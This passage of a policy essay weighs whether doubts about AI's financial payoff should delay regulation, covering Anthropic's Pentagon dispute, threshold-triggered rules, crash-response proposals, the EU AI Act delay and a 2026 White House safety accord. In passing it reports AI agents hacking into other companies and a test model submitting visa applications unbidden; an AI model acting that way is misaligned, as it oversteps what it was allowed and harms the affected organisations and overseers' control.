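Anthropic has also given up money for its principles. In February 2026, it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of Claude because it would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and told a court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

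The dispute was unresolved when Anthropic listed its shares. A federal district court largely sided with the company in August, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the market rewarded this refusal. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, and businesses that wanted AI they could trust kept buying from it. But its revenue also grew about 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the second, as much as its valuation did, so growth alone could explain the rise. The valuation is evidence, at most, that a costly refusal did not frighten investors away.

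Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because of Anthropic's duty to the public. The shares sold for more than the planned range. Buyers may not have minded the possibility of a pause, or they may have thought it would never happen, and the price doesn't show which.

The essay's broader claim is that markets reward safety they can see and ignore restraint in training, which they can't. Its main example fits this poorly, because SaferAI's downgrade of Anthropic was public and still had no apparent effect on the company's fundraising. The Pentagon could also see Anthropic's refusal, and punished the company for it.

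Customers' willingness to pay for safety seems to depend more on who benefits from it than on whether anyone can verify it. A bank gains directly from a model that keeps its data private, so it will pay extra for one. It gains very little from a six-month pause in training, because nearly all the benefit goes to other people. Even if outside evaluators proved that the pause took place, the bank would have little reason to pay for it.

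Employees may be an exception, since they can see much of what happens in training and many of them care about it. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence while trying to improve their safety practices.

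## How doubts about the payoff bear on when governments act

Governments can make every AI company test its models or slow down at the same time, which no company can do alone. People who doubt that AI investment will pay off soon often conclude that governments needn't hurry. Whether they are right depends on exactly what they doubt and how long it takes to put a law in place.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to start early

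Early rules may fit the wrong technology. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Governments also have less evidence early on, so they may spend years regulating a small danger and miss a larger one.

Rules also cost money, which is hardest on small companies. If outside testing costs $50 million per model, Alphabet can easily afford it, but a start-up with $100 million might give up. American opponents of early rules usually add that China would gain. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releasing American models could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell theirs. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) reports that President Trump gave much the same reason for cancelling a Biden-era requirement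 to share safety test results with the government.

The main reason to start early is that laws take years. The EU adopted the AI Act more than three years after the Commission proposed it, and some of its main duties won't apply until December 2027.

AI companies can also cause harm while they are losing money. In the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, it disclosed that its agents had hacked into at least two other companies.

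Weak profits can support arguments both for and against regulation. A rule that costs $1 billion a year might bankrupt a company that is already losing money. But such a company also has more reason to skip expensive tests if no rule requires them.

### When two years' waiting pays

Suppose a rule takes three years to write, pass and bring into force, and AGI will arrive in either four years or twelve:

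| | AGI in year 4 | AGI in year 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Start now (rule in force in year 3) | Rule is one year early | Rule is nine years early |
| Wait two years (rule in force in year 5) | Rule is one year late | Rule is seven years early |

Waiting does harm only if AGI arrives in year four. Let *p* be the chance of that, *L* the loss from spending a year without the rule, and *S* what the country saves by waiting, both in costs to companies and in a better rule. Waiting pays only if

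S > p × L

If the loss would be $200 billion, waiting has to save this much:

| Chance that AGI arrives in year 4 | Saving needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| 5% | $10 billion |
| 20% | $40 billion |
| 50% | $100 billion |

If the rule costs companies $5 billion a year, delaying it by two years saves them $10 billion. If waiting had no other benefit, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of AGI in year four were below 5%. It could be worthwhile at a higher chance if the later rule is much better.

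A government that waits to see which case it is in may act too late. If officials realise in year two that AGI is two years away, a rule that takes three years to put in place will come into force after AGI arrives. They can avoid this by doing the slow work early. If drafting takes two of the three years, they can start drafting now, decide in year two whether to pass the rule, and have it in force by year three.

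Doubts about the payoff should affect when governments act only if they change the chance of early AGI or the size of the loss. Suppose officials put the chance at 20% and then learn that an AI company's revenue has stopped growing. They should lower their estimate if the company's models have stopped improving, but if the cause is a price war, they have learned very little about when AGI will arrive.

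A crash could delay AGI itself, because companies would have less money for compute. If AGI moved from year four to year five, the rule would be in time despite the two-year wait, but a delay of only a few months would still leave it late.

### Rules that start when a model passes a test

A government can also pass a rule now whose duties begin only when a model reaches a measured level of ability. For example, a law might require outside security checks once a company's model can break into half of a set of test networks. Companies would pay very little until then, whether that took four years or twelve. Nobody would have to predict the date, and the rule would not depend on investors' mood.

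The threshold has to be well below the dangerous level, because companies need time to comply. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do hacking jobs that take a person a month (about 167 working hours), and the safeguards take a year to build. If the length of the jobs that models can do doubles every seven months, the threshold has to be about 51 hours. If it doubles every three and a half months, roughly the pace METR measured for programming in the year to February 2026, the threshold has to be about 16 hours. A threshold that looked cautious when legislators chose it could be too high by the time they passed the law.

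Such a rule also fails if the test measures the wrong ability, or if a company uses a dangerous model internally before anyone tests it.

The United States already has a rough version of this. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. Developers may ask whether an unreleased model is covered and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release.

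Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. A company that doesn't know the threshold can't plan for it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat all companies alike. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because companies could train their models on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the threshold or the procedure.

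### Ramzanali's plans for after a crash

Asad Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group. In *After the AI Crash* (March 2026), Ramzanali argued that Congress should prepare its response to a crash before one happens, because legislators in a hurry drop any reform that takes time to work out.

His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. It set up a system for listing the financial companies whose failure would endanger everyone else, yet in 2023 the government had to rescue Silicon Valley Bank, which was not on the list. The largest banks have also grown since 2008.

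One reform of that period supports Ramzanali's argument because it had been proposed early enough. In *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, he told Hendrix (2026) that the law created a consumer finance agency partly because Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed one before the crisis. Much of the discussion of more ambitious ideas, such as banking at post offices, came about five years too late.

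Ramzanali considers two kinds of crash. In the milder one, most of the harm stays within the technology industry, as it did after 2000. In the worse one, losses spread through lenders, insurers and pension funds, as they did in 2008. His main proposals are:

| Problem | What Congress would do |
|---|---|
| Circular financing | Ban suppliers from buying shares in their customers, if such deals helped cause the crash, and prosecute any fraud |
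| Idle data centres | Let public research bodies buy them cheaply and run them as a public cloud |
| Companies cut research | Pay for AI research in areas such as medicine and weather forecasting |
| Lost jobs | Raise and extend unemployment benefits, drop work requirements for other aid, and hire programmers and designers for public work |
| Companies own both models and data centres | Force them to split |
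| A few companies dominate chips, cloud computing and models | Make them treat customers equally, and create an agency to enforce this |
| Companies become desperate for revenue | Ban advertising, prices and wages based on surveillance |

Ramzanali calls the forced split a "Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 law that separated deposit-taking banks from those that trade in securities. Alphabet would have to give up Google Cloud, its chips and its data centres. OpenAI would have to leave Stargate and sell its shares in the chip company AMD. He thinks cloud and chip companies would then have much less reason to subsidise AI development.

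This proposal would probably affect AI progress more than any of the others. Google DeepMind would have to buy its compute from a separate company and might have to persuade outside investors to pay for it. That might slow the race, or it might leave DeepMind as dependent on impatient investors as OpenAI is.

The public cloud has a more practical problem, because chips lose their value quickly. If the government took three years to buy and reopen a failed data centre, much of the hardware would be out of date. University researchers could still use the chips, though, because they care less than companies do about having the newest ones.

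Few of the proposals would make a dangerous model safer. The closest is a rule requiring cloud companies to know who their customers are, which could help stop criminals from renting large amounts of compute. The plan would not require anyone to test a model before release, even if Congress adopted all of it.

Politicians of both parties have shown some interest in planning for a crash. Warren, now a Democratic senator, and Republican senator Marsha Blackburn spoke at an event on Ramzanali's paper. But the Blackburn remarks that Vanderbilt Law School published are about giving companies a single set of national rules so that they can invest with confidence, which is very different from breaking them up.

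### Whether weaker companies are easier to restrain

Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns against AI development, expects a crash to help people who want to restrict AI. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, written soon after CoreWeave's 2025 share listing, Ellen argues that executives without money would struggle to resist a coordinated campaign while journalists turned on them and the public grew angry about the waste. Ellen would rather campaign during a crash than wait for a serious accident, because AI that could cause one may already be very powerful and its makers might still have political support.

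But Ellen doesn't think the AI safety community could lead that campaign. Many of its members advise governments and companies on the assumption that AI will soon be very powerful, and after a crash people would ridicule that assumption. Ellen therefore wants to fund a separate movement of people who already object to AI, including artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and some Christians.

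People who replied to the post raised good objections:

- AI companies could cut their research spending quickly, while data-centre owners would be stuck with too much capacity. Compute would then become cheap, which would help the AI companies survive.
- A larger company would probably buy a failed developer. OpenAI might become part of Microsoft, for example.
- People would go on using AI, so the public might see a change of owners rather than the failure of a technology.

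Ellen accepted the point about cheap compute and worried that researchers no longer under pressure to release products might use the idle chips to invent more efficient kinds of AI.

The companies' finances have also changed greatly since Ellen wrote. Anthropic was then losing billions of dollars a year, but it could now probably survive several years without growth. A crash would mainly weaken OpenAI and the companies that borrowed to build data centres. Restricting OpenAI alone would not slow its rivals, so campaigners would still need a law that covered all AI companies.

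### Who would lose credibility

Anton Leicht agrees with Ellen that a crash would hurt the people who warn about powerful AI, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Bubble Politics* he argues that these people earned their influence by correctly predicting that AI would progress faster than others expected. If AI shares collapsed, officials might decide that the warnings had been wrong, even if the models were still improving.

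Suppose an adviser told a senator in 2025 that AI would soon be able to design weapons, and supported this with charts of rising investment. If investment then fell by half, the senator might reasonably ask what else the adviser had got wrong. The adviser could answer that investment and ability differ, but Leicht thinks that repeating that distinction in public would only remind people of the original prediction.

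He expects policies that favour the industry to suffer as well. Governments have given AI companies faster permits and other help on the promise of growth and national strength. Environmentalists, trade unions and copyright owners who lost those arguments would say that events had proved them right.

He thinks populist policies would gain the most. These might be crackdowns on technology companies in general, and they could fail to address the most serious risks. For example, a law banning new data centres in one state would not affect a dangerous model running in another.

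Leicht advises people whose arguments depended on fast progress to stay quiet for a while after a crash. This is hard to reconcile with Ramzanali's account of 2008, in which the ideas people had ready shaped the reforms. If safety advocates are silent while Congress is writing a law, the law may contain nothing they want. They could reduce this risk by preparing proposals before a crash and letting people whose arguments relied less on fast progress present them.

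Leicht, Ellen and Ramzanali all expect a crash to increase support for restricting technology companies. Ramzanali and Ellen see that as an opportunity, while Leicht fears that badly designed rules would replace better ones. None of them gives much reason to expect a crash to produce rules about catastrophic risk.

The November 2026 midterm elections are the closest thing to a test of Leicht's argument. Voters backed moratoriums on new data centres just after AI shares had fallen sharply, as the argument would suggest. But campaigns for such measures usually start many months before the vote, and people had been complaining about data centres and electricity bills long before the shares fell.

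### What China might gain

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes a crash in which American companies raise their prices and focus on wealthy customers and military contracts. Chinese companies then sell cheaper open-weight models to the rest of the world, especially poorer countries. Once a government has built Chinese AI into its phone networks and public services, switching suppliers becomes expensive. The article also predicts that governance will split, with China focusing on civilian use and Western countries on military use and security.

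China may be less exposed because its government and companies have concentrated on using AI in factories, logistics and public services, as Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. But part of Chatham House's reasoning relied on the mistaken assumption that language models had reached a plateau. A chip shortage also limits how much Chinese companies can sell, and in July 2026 it forced Moonshot to turn away new subscribers.

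If American officials believed this account, a crash would probably make them slower to regulate. They could say that new rules would put companies already losing customers to China out of business. They might also tighten controls on chip exports, as Chatham House expects, though Chinese companies could respond by developing more of their own technology.

The turn to military contracts also counts against Ellen's view. A company that depends on the Pentagon might be short of money and still have a powerful protector in government.

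### Who should pay for a rescue

The debate over rescuing AI companies began in earnest in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea of government loan guarantees. Sam Altman quickly denied that the company wanted a bailout, saying, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail" (quoted in MacCarthy 2025, *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts*).

MacCarthy and Ramzanali both think governments should hold him to that. Ramzanali points out that the usual reason for rescuing a bank doesn't apply to OpenAI, because it doesn't hold people's savings. When a bank fails, ordinary people can lose their deposits, and frightened customers of other banks may withdraw theirs. He would allow financial relief only if the public got something of similar value in return, such as shares.

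Governments can also rescue an industry indirectly. Ramzanali told Hendrix that he worried about a "slow bailout" through tax breaks and overpriced government contracts. Missouri, for example, exempts a data centre from state and local sales taxes if the owner invests $25 million and creates ten jobs. MacCarthy objects to a $1 billion federal loan guarantee for reopening the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to supply a Microsoft data centre.

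Buying failed data centres, as Ramzanali proposes, could itself be a rescue, depending on the price. Suppose a company fails owing $10 billion on a data centre that is now worth $4 billion. If the government buys the data centre for $4 billion, the lenders lose $6 billion and the public owns an asset worth what it paid. If the government instead buys the loans for the full $10 billion, the lenders lose nothing and the public takes the $6 billion loss.

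A ban on rescues would be hardest to keep in the kind of crash Ramzanali fears most. He notes that much of the "private" credit behind data centres comes from pension funds and life insurers. Congress could easily refuse to rescue OpenAI, but refusing an insurer that millions of people rely on would be much harder. Andrew Odlyzko, who studies financial manias, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the Federal Reserve would probably put huge amounts of money into the financial system. He thought this would help the rich most and might lead to "true populist movements".

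MacCarthy wants governments to protect electricity customers in advance. If a utility builds a power station for a data centre that then closes, other customers may have to pay for it. He proposes a separate electricity rate for AI data centres, an upfront connection fee, and a minimum payment even if the data centre uses less power than planned. These measures would be useful whether or not a crash came, and very difficult to introduce after one.

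A government rescue of an AI company would also affect safety rules. A government that owned shares in the company would lose money by delaying the company's models. But a company that needs public money will accept conditions it would otherwise refuse, which could include outside tests or a limit on training.

### What officials did with the doubts of August 2025

GPT-5's poor reception gave officials a chance to argue that AGI was not close. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that month that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had been wrong. Leicht reported that policymakers were asking what GPT-5's supposed failure meant for AI in general.

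These doubts supported a policy the administration already had. Trump had cancelled the Biden-era testing requirement within hours of taking office in January 2025, seven months before GPT-5 was released, so the doubts cannot have caused that decision.

The doubts also did not turn most politicians into sceptics. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Scherer complains that even the industry's critics in Washington accept that AI is about to transform the economy. His example is Senator Bernie Sanders, who warned that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs in ten years, an estimate his staff got from ChatGPT.

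Scherer thinks politicians should reject such forecasts and prepare for a crash instead. Some of his evidence is out of date, including the finding that AI slowed programmers down, which was based on tools released in early 2025. His stronger argument is that many data-centre loans fall due within a few years, so a crash could happen even if AI transformed the economy later.

### The EU's delay

The EU's decision to postpone part of the AI Act is the clearest case of a government choosing to wait. The postponed duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Pinsent Masons. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The amending law came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital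 AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, when talk of an AI bubble was common, but officials gave other reasons for it. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that they also wanted to simplify the law and reduce its cost.

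Market doubt is an even less likely explanation given what the EU left unchanged. The AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, still got its full enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the same package banned further uses of AI and expanded the Office's role. Lawmakers would be unlikely to keep the timetable for supervising powerful AI if they had lost faith in it.

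The delay was useful because companies can waste a lot of money trying to meet a duty that nobody has explained. But those that had prepared for August had already spent that money by the time the law changed.

### The letter that took Anthropic's models offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't easily tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

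Market doubt can't explain when the government acted, since investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and the company was preparing to list its shares. The government said it was worried that hostile users might get round the models' safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision came from an evaluation of the risk. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained about the safeguards beforehand (S&P Global, 2026).

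Another explanation is that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected this and doubted that the model had frightened officials much. But two weeks later the administration also pressed OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Security therefore seems to have been at least part of the reason.

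Expected profit affected how the dispute ended. Bove notes that open hostility with the government could have hindered Anthropic's listing. Anthropic promised to give federal testers its future frontier models before release. A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to settle quickly. High hopes among investors may therefore have made Anthropic easier to influence, which is nearly the opposite of what Ellen argues.

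The letter also matters to the case for waiting, because it took effect at once rather than after three years. A government that can act this fast may feel less need to pass a law early. But the letter covered only one company, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* criticises the administration for relying on broad discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. A letter can stop a release for a few weeks, but it can't create the testers and standards needed to judge whether the release should have been stopped.

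The executive order that Trump had signed ten days earlier is better evidence of how hopes for AI affect regulation, because confidence in AI, rather than doubt about it, delayed and weakened the order. Newsday reported that he had postponed a similar order in late May because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead. The earlier draft asked for access to models 90 days before release, and the final order asked for up to 30 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who attributed the delay to objections from the industry and from Sacks, who had by then left the White House.

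### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". He backed a rapid expansion of data centres the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

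The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Choose an outside auditor |
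| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board check that it is complying |

Nothing says when the auditors must finish. A company could hire one on 31 December and meet that commitment without ever completing an audit.

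Incidents seem to have influenced the accord more than markets did. Its terms include protection against AI systems getting into computers they shouldn't, and it came two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had done this. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, which gave it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting.

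The reason the deadlines came in December is less clear. AI shares had been falling for two months, but the commitments have nothing to do with debt, circular financing or anything else that was worrying investors. The fall didn't persuade officials to leave a struggling industry alone either. That is weak evidence against Leicht's prediction, though share prices had not collapsed and AI was still making obvious progress, so officials had little reason to think the warnings had been wrong.

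Falling share prices and heavy borrowing got the attention of financial regulators that autumn. Their inquiries and warnings could make it harder for a company to borrow, but they don't require anyone to test a model before releasing it.
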